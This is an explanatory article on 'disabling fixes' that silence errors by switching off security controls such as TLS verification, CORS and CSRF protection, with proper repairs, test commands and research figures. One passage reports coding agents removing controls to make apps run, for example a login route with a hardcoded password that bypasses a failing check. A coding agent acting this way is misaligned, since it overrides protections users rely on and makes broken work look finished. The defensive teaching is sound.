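# Disabling security controls to make errors disappear

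## What it means to fix an error by switching off a security check

Software that handles other people's data contains many checks that block an operation unless some condition holds. A browser opens a bank's website only if the server presents a valid certificate, and a database accepts a connection only with the right password. When a check fails, the program usually stops with an error. Somebody can get it running again by finding out why the check failed and fixing the cause, or by turning the check off. Both remove the error, and turning the check off often takes a single line.

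Suppose a short Python script downloads a report from a company's internal server using Requests, a popular library for fetching things over the web. One morning the script fails with the message `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED`. Someone looks the message up, adds `verify=False` to the line that makes the request, and reruns the script, which now downloads the report.

The message came from TLS certificate verification, in which the client checks that it has reached the server it asked for before sending data over an encrypted connection. The client relies on a trust store, a list of the certificate authorities whose signatures it accepts. According to *Advanced Usage*, part of the Requests library's manual, verification is on by default, and a certificate that fails it produces an `SSLError`. With `verify=False`, the library accepts any certificate, including one that has expired or belongs to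 a different host. The connection is still encrypted, but the client no longer verifies who is at the other end. An attacker on the network path can then carry out a man-in-the-middle attack by posing as the company's server and reading or changing the traffic.

A security control is a check in software, such as certificate verification, that blocks an action unless a condition holds. A disabling fix ends an error by turning off or loosening the security control that raised it, as `verify=False` does. A proper repair also ends the error, but the control stays on and still blocks what it should.

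The proper repair depends on the cause. Suppose the company's own certificate authority signed the internal server's certificate, but that authority is missing from the list of authorities that Requests trusts. The developer can set `verify` to the path of a file containing the authority's certificate, or put that path in the `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` environment variable. The report then arrives as it did with `verify=False`, but an impostor's certificate still produces an `SSLError`.

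### Why the error goes away

Switching off a security check removes its error message whatever caused the refusal, because the check itself produced the message. The error's disappearance is therefore no evidence that the developer has found the cause, whereas with an ordinary bug it would be at least some evidence.

The script could have failed for several unrelated reasons. The company's certificate authority might be missing from the trust store, or the certificate might have expired. The host name might not match, as in the manual's example, where a site at requestb.in presented a certificate for herokuapp.com. The developer might have set `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` correctly, but Requests ignores it when a script builds its request in advance (a "prepared request") unless the developer merges the environment settings by hand. Or an attacker might be intercepting the connection. Adding `verify=False`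 removes the error in all of these cases, and the successful run doesn't show the developer which one caused it.

A security control can be thought of as a function that takes a request and returns either "accept" or "refuse". Turning the control off replaces it with a function that returns "accept" for every request. Both this function and a correctly configured control accept a legitimate request. A developer with a broken script is normally trying a single, legitimate request.

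Fixing an error by disabling a security control is harder to notice than most bad repairs. If a programmer gets rid of an error by deleting the code that formats dates, the dates vanish and someone complains. Deleting a security control removes refusals that legitimate users were never supposed to meet, so those users are unlikely to notice the change.

The script does produce warnings, because Requests is built on the library urllib3, which since version 1.9 has printed an `InsecureRequestWarning` for each unverified request, with strong advice to add verification. But a warning doesn't stop the program, and urllib3's *Security* also points to instructions for disabling the warnings.

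### Two questions to ask of any fix

A developer can tell a proper repair from a disabling fix by checking whether the legitimate request now succeeds and whether the control still refuses an illegitimate one.

| Legitimate request succeeds? | Illegitimate request still refused? | Outcome | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Proper repair | Passes |
| Yes | No | Disabling fix | Passes |
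| No | Yes | The original fault remains | Fails |
| No | No | Protection lost, program still broken | Fails |

The last column depends only on the first. An ordinary test runs the program as its users would and checks whether it works, so it gives the same result for the top two rows. To answer the second question for the download script, the developer would have to set up a server whose certificate belongs to another host, point the script at it, and count an `SSLError` as a pass. The developer can get the report without running this test.

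Once the code works, people often move on and leave the security check off. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a question a programmer posted on Stack Overflow. The programmer's script fetched a list of addresses and wrote them to a file, and each line ended in a stray `%0A`. The script also contained `verify=False`, which turns off certificate checking and had nothing to do with the question. When given the question, the language models GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all explained the stray characters correctly and suggested a function to strip them, but none mentioned the certificate setting.

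A developer can easily loosen a security check and still have the error, as in the bottom row of the table. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, checks several types of policy before allowing an action. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied error messages*, the error message names only one type even when several deny the request. A developer who opens up the policy in the message can therefore be denied again by a different policy. The program is still broken, and the extra access stays unless the developer undoes the first change.

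The test assumes that someone knows which requests are legitimate, and the error doesn't show which ones are. The system's owner may have intended the refusal, in which case the control should stay as it is. MDN's *CORS errors*, from the reference site for web developers, says that a blocked request between websites might not be a set-up mistake.

The other complication is that the answer to the second question is often between yes and no. Many proper repairs loosen a control a little. Adding the company's authority to the trust store, for example, is meant to make the client accept certificates that it used to reject. The test is therefore whether the control accepts anything it ought to refuse, rather than whether it accepts more than before. If a developer gives a program access to the whole disk when it needs to read only one file, the control is still running but refuses much less. Giving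 more access than the refused request needed is called over-granting, and it counts as a disabling fix because the control no longer refuses what it should.

### The controls and their messages

The same choice comes up with several other controls in different parts of a system. Developers usually learn about each one from its error message.

Browsers normally don't let one website's scripts read another website's responses. Cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) lets a server tell browsers which other sites' scripts may read its responses. Most CORS errors therefore need a change on the server, and MDN's *Reason*, which covers the most common missing header, recommends adding the one site that needs access. The fix that disables the check is a wildcard, `*`, which lets every site's scripts read the responses.

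Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) is an attack in which another site makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend, such as a password change. Django, a Python web framework, guards against it with a secret in a cookie and a matching token in each form, as Django's *Cross Site Request Forgery protection* explains. A form submitted without a correct token gets a 403 error. Legitimate users can also get this error, because the secret changes at every login and forms already open in other browser tabs then stop working. In *Document the consequences of rotating the CSRF token on login*, a ticket in Django's bug tracker, Feijen suspected this was why his customers were landing on the error page. The error page that Django shows developers in debug mode lists both a genuine forgery and a mistake in using the mechanism as possible causes.

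File permissions record which accounts on a computer may read, change or run each file. Cloud permissions similarly control access to storage, databases and other rented services. By default, AWS denies any action that no policy explicitly allows. In the AWS manual's example, a user cannot view the details of one item, and an administrator fixes this by allowing only that action on that item.

Login checks verify who a user is, and authorization checks limit what that user may do. An application might let any customer log in but let each see only their own invoices. These checks are often part of the application's code, where a programmer can weaken them without changing a setting with a recognizable name.

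| Control | Message when it refuses | A disabling fix |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate verification | `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED` | `verify=False` |
| Cross-origin rules (CORS) | "has been blocked by CORS policy", or "Cross-Origin Request Blocked" in Firefox | `Access-Control-Allow-Origin: *` on private data |
| CSRF protection | "CSRF verification failed. Request aborted." | `@csrf_exempt`, which exempts a page from the check |
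| File permissions | "Permission denied" | `chmod 777`, which lets every account read, change and run the file |
| Cloud permissions | "is not authorized to perform" | A policy that allows every action |
| Login check | `401 Unauthorized` | A route that logs anyone in |
| Authorization check | `403 Forbidden` | Removing the test of the user's role |

The wording of the first CORS message comes from HTTP Toolkit's *How to Debug Any CORS Error*. Messages vary between products and versions. Both CSRF and authorization checks can return a 403, so the number alone doesn't show which control blocked the request.

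CORS also shows why the first question is about the request, not the error message. A developer can make the error go away by setting a browser request's mode to `no-cors`, but the response then has a status of 0 and a body that the script cannot read. If the script needed the data, the developer has removed only the message, and the legitimate request has still failed.

### Code that never had the control

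Much insecure software contains no disabling fix because the control was never there. The resulting security hole may be the same, but a missing control raises no error, so nobody ever saw a refusal and decided what to do about it.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 publicly deployed web applications for *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* and found 1,186 vulnerabilities. People had built the applications almost entirely by describing what they wanted to a coding agent, a language model that edits files, runs the program, reads the result and repeats. Two of the researchers then examined the code, change history and comments to determine how each vulnerability was introduced.

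Deng and colleagues attribute 100 cases, or 8.4%, to what they call function-fix side effects, where someone resolved a visible error by weakening or bypassing a security control. In one application, logins through an outside service called Supabase were failing. The fix was a new login route that bypassed the failing check and used a fixed user name and password written into the code. Deng and colleagues say such fixes often remain because the application appears to work.

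A much larger group, 658 vulnerabilities or 55.5%, came from what the researchers call hidden security rules, requirements the code had to meet but nobody had spelled out. One application wrote outside text straight into a web page without first making it harmless, and no check had ever refused that text. The disabling fixes were fewer but tended to be more severe. The researchers rated 77% of them critical or high, compared with 58% of the vulnerabilities from hidden rules.

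The figure of 100 could be too low, because the researchers worked from saved changes, and a control that an agent wrote and then removed before saving would leave little trace. One borderline case is a login route with a note in the code to add a password check later. Until then, it logged the user in without one. Deng and colleagues count this as a forgotten obligation, which seems right, since there was no working check to disable.

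Studies that look only at finished code cannot make this distinction. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reviews 69 papers on misuse of the functions that libraries provide for encryption, login and similar jobs. Its opening example is an app whose developer chose to trust all server host names, which allows the same man-in-the-middle attack as the download script. The code doesn't show whether that developer was getting rid of an error, copying an example or misunderstanding the setting. The literature on misuse shows that these settings are a problem in real software, but it is a poor guide to how many of them began as fixes.

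### When switching it off is right

Sometimes a security check has no attack to prevent. On a test machine with invented data and no outside network, no attacker can pose as the server and there is nothing worth stealing. The Requests manual says that `verify=False` may be useful during local development or testing. MDN likewise accepts the CORS wildcard for public data, which anyone is meant to read. Some URLs on a website also need no CSRF check, such as those that never rely on a browser's login cookie.

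Advice on disabling certificate checks conflicts. CodeQL's *Request without certificate validation*, which documents a rule in a tool that scans code for security flaws, tells programmers never to use `verify=False`. OpenStack's *Validate certificates on HTTPS connections to avoid man-in-the-middle attacks*, a guideline for developers of an open-source cloud platform, also marks that setting as incorrect. But it says that where a library can ignore verification failures, the people who install the software should get that option and choose their own level of risk.

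The flat prohibition makes sense for a scanner, which can check the code but not the network it will run on, even though it seems too strict for an isolated machine. A script written with `verify=False` for a test machine may later go into service with that line still in it. Developers can usually avoid this. If the test server has its own certificate, they can set `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` on the test machine to a file that includes it, and leave the code unchanged. The exception then stays on the test machine when the script moves.

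## Turning off TLS certificate verification

A TLS certificate is a file that links a server's name to a public key, and a certificate authority signs it to vouch for the link. Anyone can copy a site's certificate, but a copy alone doesn't let an attacker pose as the server, because the server also has to use a matching private key at the start of every connection. The attacker has to present a different certificate, and the client has to detect the substitution.

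### How a client checks a certificate

A certificate authority usually keeps its main key, called the root key, offline. It uses that key to sign an intermediate certificate, then uses the intermediate's key for the daily work of signing server certificates. The server should send its own certificate along with any intermediates. It needn't send the root certificate, because the client should already have a copy in its trust store.

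The client starts with the server's certificate and looks for the certificate of the authority that signed it, then for the one above that, until it reaches a root in the trust store. It checks every signature along this path and checks that no certificate has expired. It also checks that each intermediate certificate is marked as belonging to an authority. Without that check, anyone with an ordinary website certificate could sign certificates that clients would accept for other sites, such as a bank's.

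Last, the client compares the host name it asked for with the names in the server's certificate. It needs both a matching name and a path to a trusted root. The path shows that a trusted authority issued the certificate, but an attacker can get a genuine certificate for their own domain. A matching name isn't enough by itself either, because anyone can make a certificate and put any name in it.

A full check also covers revocation, in which an authority withdraws a certificate before it expires. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, 2012) found that software outside browsers handled revocation badly or not at all.

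Each step can fail with no attacker around:

| Step | Innocent cause | Typical message | Proper repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path to a root | The server doesn't send its intermediate certificate | `unable to get local issuer certificate` | Install the full chain on the server |
| Path to a root | A company proxy re-signs the traffic | The same, or `self-signed certificate in certificate chain` | Add the proxy's root to the client's trust store |
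| Path to a root | The client's trust store is out of date | `unable to get local issuer certificate` | Update the trust store |
| Path to a root | A test server signed its own certificate | `self-signed certificate` | Trust that certificate on the test machine only |
| Signatures | An old certificate uses a signing method the client no longer accepts | `CA signature digest algorithm too weak` | Issue a new certificate |
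| Dates | The certificate has run out, or the client's clock is wrong | `certificate has expired` | Renew the certificate or correct the clock |
| Host name | The client uses a name or address that the certificate doesn't list | `hostname mismatch` | Use a listed name, or issue a certificate that includes the new one |

The error's wording comes from OpenSSL, the library that checks certificates for Python, Node.js and other software. A badly configured server, a company proxy or an old trust store can cause the same message, and each has to be fixed in a different place. For instance, a developer can't properly fix a missing intermediate certificate from the client's side, because the server's operator has to install it.

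The fact that a site opens normally in a browser doesn't show that a script's certificate check is too strict, though developers often assume it does. Browsers can often supply a missing intermediate certificate, and many use the operating system's trust store, which a script may ignore.

### Encryption with the wrong party

With verification off, the connection is still encrypted, but the client agrees on an encryption key with whoever answers. Suppose an attacker runs the Wi-Fi in a café and directs a laptop's request for a bank to the attacker's machine. The laptop sets up an encrypted connection with that machine, which opens a second encrypted connection to the bank. The attacker decrypts what arrives on one connection, reads or changes it, and re-encrypts it for the other. The laptop gets the bank's real replies, so nothing seems wrong.

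Encryption without verification still keeps out someone who only listens. But an attacker who can answer in the server's place gets everything.

Georgiev and colleagues quote a programmer who wanted a client to accept any certificate "because I'm only ever pointing to one server". They call this reasoning fallacious. Although the code specifies which server to contact, the network determines which machine responds, and the client can only tell whether it is the right one by checking the certificate.

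### What each switch removes

Most programming tools have an option to turn verification off. Some of these options disable both the path check and the name check, and others disable only one.

| Disabling fix | Path check | Name check | Proper repair for a missing authority or wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify=False` (Requests) | Off | Off | Set `verify` to a file of trusted authorities |
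| `curl -k` | Off | Off | `--cacert` with such a file |
| `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0` (Node.js) | Off | Off | `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` |
| `InsecureSkipVerify: true` (Go) | Off | Off | `RootCAs` for the authority, `ServerName` for the name |
| A Java trust manager that accepts everything | Off | May stay on | A trust store that contains the authority |
| A host-name verifier that always returns true | On | Off | Correct the name, or the certificate |

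They also differ in scope. `curl -k` affects one command. The Node.js variable changes the default for every connection the process makes, and programs started by that process normally inherit the variable. A developer who sets it to reach one test server whose certificate fails verification may also turn off verification for the payment service.

In Java, a trust manager examines the certificate path and rejects a certificate by raising an error in its `checkServerTrusted` method. If a developer replaces that method with an empty one, it never raises an error, so every certificate passes. The separate name check may still run, but it gives no protection, because the attacker can put the right name in a self-made certificate.

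With a host-name verifier that always returns true, the client rejects self-made certificates but accepts a trusted authority's certificate for any domain. This makes an attack slightly harder, but not much harder for someone who owns a domain.

### A company proxy, from error to repair

Many companies inspect their employees' encrypted traffic with a proxy, an authorised man in the middle that decrypts the traffic on each outgoing connection and forwards it over a second one. The proxy creates a certificate for each site and signs it with the company's own root certificate, which the IT department installs on staff computers. Programs that don't read the computer's trust store reject those certificates.

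Cisco's *Resolve Claude AI SSL Certificate Verification Failure in Visual Studio* describes a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, couldn't connect from a code editor behind Cisco's inspection service. Claude still worked in a browser on the same machine. The service's root certificate was already in the machine's trust store, but Node.js, which the agent runs on, hadn't used it. Setting `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` to the path of that certificate and restarting the editor fixed the problem.

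Cisco adds that exempting Anthropic's address from inspection had not helped. This is a little odd, since an exempted connection should carry Anthropic's own certificate, which Node.js would normally accept. Perhaps the exemption never took effect. Checking the certificate that arrives would settle such questions and is the best place to start.

Suppose an employee's Node.js program, `report.js`, downloads a file from `https://reports.example.com`. At home it works. In the office it stops with `unable to get local issuer certificate`. The employee first prints the chain that the server seems to be sending:

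```
openssl s_client -connect reports.example.com:443 \
  -servername reports.example.com -showcerts </dev/null
```

Each certificate in the output has a subject, marked `s:`, and an issuer, marked `i:`. At home the issuer is a well-known public authority. In the office it is "Example Corp Proxy CA", so something on the office network is re-signing the traffic. Had the issuer been a public authority in both places, the employee would have looked for a missing intermediate certificate or an old trust store. (If programs in the office have to be told the proxy's address, the command needs it too, through the `-proxy` option.)

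An attack can also produce an unexpected issuer, so the employee should ask the IT department whether the proxy is theirs. The employee should also get the root certificate from IT, not from the suspicious connection, because anyone can name a certificate "Example Corp Proxy CA". Comparing fingerprints, short codes computed from a certificate's contents, shows whether the connection's copy matches IT's.

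With the root saved in a file, the employee runs the program again:

```
NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS=/etc/ssl/example-proxy-root.pem node report.js
```

Node.js adds this certificate to its built-in list when it starts, and the download succeeds. (The equivalent variable for Requests replaces the list instead of adding to it, so that file should contain the public authorities as well.)

So far the employee knows only that the legitimate request works, which would also be true after a disabling fix. To find out whether the program still refuses an impostor, the employee makes a forged certificate with the right name and starts a small server that uses it:

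```
openssl req -x509 -newkey rsa:2048 -nodes -days 1 \
  -keyout fake.key -out fake.pem \
  -subj "/CN=reports.example.com" \
  -addext "subjectAltName=DNS:reports.example.com"
openssl s_server -accept 8443 -cert fake.pem -key fake.key -www
```

The employee then adds a line to the computer's hosts file so that `reports.example.com` resolves to `127.0.0.1`, the computer itself, and points the program at port 8443. With `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` still set to the proxy's root, the program should stop with the error `self-signed certificate`. If the employee runs it again with `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0`, it should connect. A successful second run shows that the forged server was working and that verification blocked the first connection.

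The forged certificate carries the right name, so the test covers only the path check. To test the name check, the employee can set `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` to `fake.pem` for a single run, so that Node.js trusts the forged certificate. The employee then adds another line to the hosts file that points `wrong.example.com` to the same server, and connects using that name. Node.js should reject the connection because the name doesn't match. Afterwards the employee deletes both lines from the hosts file, along with the forged files.

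Visiting a public website with a deliberately bad certificate would be easier, but in this office the proxy would receive the certificate first, so the result would depend on how the proxy handled it.

The repair makes the program trust any certificate that the proxy signs, for any site, and rely on the proxy to verify the real servers. Someone who stole the proxy's signing key could impersonate any site to these computers. But the company accepted that risk when it set up the inspection, and certificate verification still blocks attackers who don't have the key.

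### What researchers found in 2012

Security researchers began studying the misuse of these settings in earnest in 2012. Mousavi and colleagues found no earlier study for their review of security-library misuse. Two papers from that year showed how common the problem was in software that people relied on for money and passwords. Both use the name SSL, after the older protocol that TLS replaced.

Georgiev and colleagues tested non-browser programs, such as payment libraries, cloud-storage clients, chat programs and banking apps. They used false address records to divert each program's connections to a simulated attack server. This server presented a self-signed certificate with the right name, a self-signed certificate with a wrong name, and a valid certificate that a trusted authority had issued for the domain AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us. If a program accepted any of them, the researchers examined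 its code or behaviour to find out why.

The programs that failed included Amazon's and PayPal's libraries for online shops, Chase bank's Android app, and the chat program Trillian. The paper collects cases and gives no overall failure rate. It is more useful for the causes it identifies, because only some of the failures came from turning off verification to make an error go away.

In four open-source shopping carts, nearly all the add-ons that connect to payment companies turned off certificate verification. According to a comment in one ZenCart add-on, this was for compatibility with some Windows servers, so it is a fairly clear case of disabling a control to avoid errors. The Chase app replaced Android's trust manager with one that checked at most the certificate's dates. The code still contained a call to the real check, but the program could never reach it. The researchers guessed that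 somebody had added a temporary patch during development and forgotten to remove it.

They found enough forgotten test settings to advise developers to test with a temporary trust store and leave verification on in the code.

An early version of PayPal's PHP library switched off both certificate checks in curl, the tool it used for connections. In April 2012 PayPal tried to fix this with a new version that set both options to `TRUE`, but the option for host names took a number. PHP converted `TRUE` to 1, which made curl check only that the certificate contained some name. The default value of 2 would have made it check that the name matched. Like the old version, the new one worked with PayPal's server but accepted a certificate for the wrong site. A test with such a certificate would have exposed the mistake.

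Georgiev and colleagues called curl's interface "almost perversely bad". Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2012), replied within days on the project's mailing list, in a post also titled *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*. He traced the remark to this single option, which had three possible values where programmers expected two.

The researchers also wrote that disabling validation seemed to be developers' "preferred solution" to any trouble with SSL libraries. They supported this with a few quotations from programming forums, a tutorial and a blog, so the claim is better read as an informed impression than as a measurement.

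For the second paper, *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android* (2012), Fahl, Harbach and colleagues built a tool called MalloDroid that searches an Android app's code for signs of faulty certificate checking. They ran it on 13,500 popular free apps from Google's store and found potentially vulnerable code in 1,074, or 8%. Because code in an app may never run, they also chose 100 apps to examine by hand, and carried out successful man-in-the-middle attacks on 41. Neither number is the share of all apps that an attacker could have exploited, because the 8% counts only suspicious code and the 41 came from a group chosen for closer study.

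### Android apps since then

The papers attracted plenty of attention but did not end the practice. Three years later, *Danger is my middle name* (Onwuzurike and De Cristofaro, 2015) reported that 32 of the 100 Android apps tested, each with at least ten million downloads, accepted all certificates and all host names.

In *Okara*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent measurement. They collected the latest versions, as of March 2025, of about 20,000 popular apps from Google Play and as many from AppChina, a store that serves mainland China. They ran each app on a simulated phone, clicked through it automatically and tried to intercept its connections. In one test they presented a certificate from an authority the phone didn't trust, and in another a trusted certificate for the wrong domain. Of the 37,349 apps they managed to analyse, 8,374 accepted at least one of these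 certificates on at least one connection.

That comes to 22.4% overall, but the rate was 39.4% on AppChina and 3.2% on Google Play. The overall figure depends on the mix of apps from the two stores, so the separate rates are more informative. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers' habits, the libraries they use and their awareness of security may explain the gap. Google Play's rules for apps may also contribute.

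Google's store may well have improved since 2012, but the difference between the 8% reported then and the later 3.2% doesn't measure the improvement, because Fahl and colleagues counted suspicious code and Yang and colleagues counted successful interceptions.

The new figures are probably too low, because the automatic clicking missed parts of the apps. Yang and colleagues had built a version in which a language model chose where to click, but for the full scan they used random clicks, which were faster. In a trial on 100 apps, random clicking found between 58% and 74% of the apps that the researchers had manually confirmed were vulnerable.

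Most of the vulnerable apps checked certificates on most of their connections. In the median vulnerable app from AppChina, only a tenth of the connections were open to interception. But the exposed connections can be important. When the researchers tested 100 popular vulnerable apps by hand, 39 exposed a connection involved in logging in, 27 exposed one that delivered program code, and 13 exposed one that handled payments.

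One reason for the mixture is that apps include other people's code. Yang and colleagues located the faulty checks in about half of the vulnerable apps. The most common faults were an empty trust manager and a host-name verifier that always returns true, both already familiar in 2012. At least 41% of the faulty pieces of code came from outside libraries, and one library, JPush, accounted for faults in 558 apps. A developer can therefore leave verification on in all their own code and still ship an app in which a library turns it off.

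The faults also tend to last for years. The researchers tested versions of 100 vulnerable apps from the previous five years, with at most one version for every three months. The median app had been vulnerable for 1,384 days, or 92% of the time covered, and developers had ever fixed the problem in only 13% of the apps. This probably overstates how long such faults usually last, because the researchers started from apps already known to be vulnerable, and apps whose developers had fixed the fault for good were less likely to be in the sample. The researchers also emailed the developers of 726 apps to warn them, and had received no reply when they submitted the paper.

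The same line of code can also affect robots. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) took apart the phone app that owners use to control the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They found a host-name verifier that returns true for any name.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the app accepts every certificate, but the code they describe replaces only the hostname check. If Android's usual check that a certificate traces back to a trusted authority remains in place, the app might still reject a self-signed certificate. Even then, an attacker on the network path with a valid certificate for their own domain could read and change the app's traffic to Unitree's servers, including login tokens and the messages that set up the robot's remote-control connection.

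## Opening cross-origin access and removing CSRF protection

Certificate verification protects users from impostor servers. Browsers also have to protect them from malicious websites with valid certificates, because a browser that runs such a site's scripts may also hold the login cookies for the user's bank.

### What the same-origin policy restricts

Browsers isolate websites from each other with the same-origin policy, which Netscape introduced in the 1990s. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port, so `http://localhost:3000` and `http://localhost:8000` are separate origins because their ports differ, even though both are on the same computer.

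The same-origin policy restricts reading much more than sending. A page on `evil.example` can submit a form to a bank's website, and the browser may attach the user's cookies for the bank. But the page's scripts can't read the reply. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *We Still Don’t Have Secure Cross-Domain Requests*, call this kind of access "write-only".

A server can make an exception through CORS, which works in three steps:

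1. The browser adds an `Origin` header to the request, which contains the origin of the page.
2. The server sends its response. To share it, the server includes an `Access-Control-Allow-Origin` header.
3. The browser passes the response to the page's script only if that header contains the page's origin or `*`.

When a browser sends a cross-origin request without a preflight, the server receives the request and acts on it before the browser makes any CORS check. A request to delete a record can therefore succeed even though the console shows an error. Developers often believe that CORS blocks such requests.

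The browser does hold back some requests. It immediately sends any request that an HTML form could produce, because forms have always been able to send GET and POST requests to other sites. Before a request that no form could produce, such as a DELETE or a POST with a JSON body, it sends a preflight, a short `OPTIONS` request to check whether the server accepts the real one. If the server's response doesn't allow the real request, the browser never sends it.

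MDN's *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)* explains that CORS lets form-like requests through because server operators should already have protection against CSRF. CORS therefore assumes that this protection is in place and does not replace it. The guide *Cross-origin resource sharing (CORS)* from PortSwigger, which makes security-testing tools, also warns against treating CORS as CSRF protection.

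The browser enforces CORS, so the error appears there, but only the server can grant permission. The script that made the request receives only a generic failure, and the developer has to look in the browser's console for the reason. Command-line tools such as `curl` don't enforce CORS, so the same request works from a terminal, and the developer may conclude that the browser is at fault.

### A page on port 3000 and an API on port 8000

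Suppose a developer is building an invoicing application. The page comes from `http://localhost:3000`, the data comes from an API on port 8000, and a session cookie identifies the logged-in user. The page requests the user's invoices:

```
fetch("http://localhost:8000/api/invoices", { credentials: "include" })
```

The `credentials` option makes the browser attach cookies. The request and response look like this:

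```
GET /api/invoices HTTP/1.1
Host: localhost:8000
Origin: http://localhost:3000
Cookie: session=8f2c

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json

[{"customer": "Acme", "amount": 1200}]
```

The API's log shows a success, and the browser's console shows a CORS error. The invoices reached the browser, which withheld them from the page because the response contained no permission. The proper repair is to add these headers to the response:

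```
Access-Control-Allow-Origin: http://localhost:3000
Access-Control-Allow-Credentials: true
Vary: Origin
```

Because the request included a cookie, the page can read the response only if both `Access-Control` headers are present. `Vary: Origin` makes caches store a separate copy for each origin. Without it, a cache could give one site a response that names another, causing intermittent CORS errors in an otherwise correctly configured API.

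When the page saves a new invoice as JSON, the browser sends a preflight first:

```
OPTIONS /api/invoices HTTP/1.1
Host: localhost:8000
Origin: http://localhost:3000
Access-Control-Request-Method: POST
Access-Control-Request-Headers: content-type

HTTP/1.1 204 No Content
Access-Control-Allow-Origin: http://localhost:3000
Access-Control-Allow-Credentials: true
Access-Control-Allow-Methods: GET, POST
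Access-Control-Allow-Headers: Content-Type
Vary: Origin
```

A preflight `OPTIONS` request never carries cookies. If the API requires a login for every request, it answers the preflight with a 401, and the browser reports a CORS error. A developer could remove that error by removing the login check from the route. The correct fix is to answer `OPTIONS` requests before the login check runs and keep the check for the POST that follows.

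### List, wildcard or echo

An `Access-Control-Allow-Origin` header can hold a single origin, the word `null` or the wildcard `*`. It can't hold a list. A server that shares data with several sites has to keep the list in its own code and pick the right origin for each response, as in this Python example:

```python
ALLOWED = {"http://localhost:3000", "https://app.example.com"}

origin = request.headers.get("Origin")
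if origin in ALLOWED:
    response.headers["Access-Control-Allow-Origin"] = origin
    response.headers["Access-Control-Allow-Credentials"] = "true"
response.headers["Vary"] = "Origin"
```

(In production, the list should leave out the `localhost` entry.) If a developer deletes the line that begins with `if`, the server echoes back whatever origin it receives. The invoicing page works either way. The difference appears when a script on another site asks for the data:

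| Server's rule | Header sent to `https://evil.example` | Can `evil.example` read a response requested without cookies? | And one requested with cookies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | None | No | No |
| Wildcard | `*` | Yes | No |
| Echo, with credentials allowed | `https://evil.example` | Yes | Yes, if the browser sends the cookies |

The wildcard `*` is a popular first attempt. According to *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026), it is the common human answer on Stack Overflow, while language models more often list specific origins. However, the paper's example of a model answer also uses `*`.

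The wildcard is fine for public data, but a server without a login isn't necessarily public. The WHATWG standard that now defines CORS requires servers to opt in partly to prevent leaks from behind company firewalls. An employee's browser can reach an internal server that outsiders can't. If that server sends the wildcard, a script on an outside website the employee visits may be able to read the server's data.

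The wildcard doesn't work for the invoicing page because browsers reject it for requests with credentials. MDN lists the error as "Credential is not supported if the CORS header 'Access-Control-Allow-Origin' is '*'". MDN's client-side fix is to stop sending credentials, but the page needs the login cookie. The server therefore has to name an origin, and the quickest way to name the right one every time is to copy it from the request. The rule that keeps the wildcard away from private data can thus lead a developer to a worse setting, which can expose that data to any site.

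It is hard to know how many developers replace the wildcard with an echo by hand, but some software made the change automatically. Chen and colleagues examined 11 popular packages that add CORS to web frameworks. Eight of them echoed the request's origin when a developer set the wildcard and also allowed credentials. After the researchers reported this, the makers of Tomcat, Yii and Go-CORS changed their software, and the makers of ASP.NET promised a fix in a later version.

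With the echo in place, an attacker only needs a logged-in user to visit `evil.example`. A script there makes the same `fetch` call as the invoicing page, the browser sends the session cookie, and the API returns the invoices and allows `evil.example` to read them. The script could also request a page and read its CSRF token, so an echo can defeat CSRF protection too.

Cookie rules now limit this attack. In a discussion of the standard, colinclerk (2021) pointed out that browsers were starting to treat cookies as `SameSite=Lax` by default, which keeps them off such requests from other sites whatever the CORS headers permit. However, MDN notes that the default differs between browsers. A company whose page and API are on unrelated domains also has to opt out with `SameSite=None` for its cookie to reach the API, and such applications are the most likely to need CORS with credentials. Browsers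 still send Lax cookies between subdomains of the same domain, so echoing the request's origin can expose data to a compromised subdomain.

To check the repair, the developer can send the API a foreign origin:

```
curl -i -b "session=8f2c" -H "Origin: https://evil.example" \
  http://localhost:8000/api/invoices
```

`curl` ignores CORS, so the response will still contain the invoices. The test passes if the response has no `Access-Control-Allow-Origin` header containing `https://evil.example` or `*`. Repeating the test with `null` and `http://localhost:3000.evil.example` is worthwhile because servers mistakenly allow those origins too.

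### How common the mistakes were

Chen and colleagues ran essentially this test on about 97 million subdomains of the 50,000 most popular websites on the Alexa list, sending each subdomain requests with various `Origin` headers. They found CORS set up on 481,589 subdomains, and 132,476 of those (27.5%) had at least one insecure setting.

The table lists the more common mistakes as shares of the subdomains that used CORS and of their 22,049 main domains. In the table, `example.com` is the trusted site.

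| Mistake | Origin that the server wrongly trusts | Subdomains | Main domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting every subdomain | Any subdomain, however insecure | 17.5% | 4.5% |
| Trusting the unencrypted site | `http://example.com` | 12.7% | 4.7% |
| Checking only how the name ends | `attackexample.com` | 6.8% | 1.7% |
| Echoing any origin | All of them | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Trusting `null` | Any site that uses a sandboxed frame | 0.8% | 0.8% |
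| Checking only how the name begins | `example.com.attacker.com` | 0.4% | 1.4% |

The headline figure of 27.5% comes mostly from the two mistakes at the top of the table, which an attacker can exploit only with the help of another weakness. At FedEx, for example, the encrypted site trusted the unencrypted one. The researchers showed that a man-in-the-middle attacker could insert a script into the unencrypted page and use it to read a customer's account details. About 10.4% of the subdomains trusted an origin that an attacker could simply control, which is the better figure for servers open to any hostile website.

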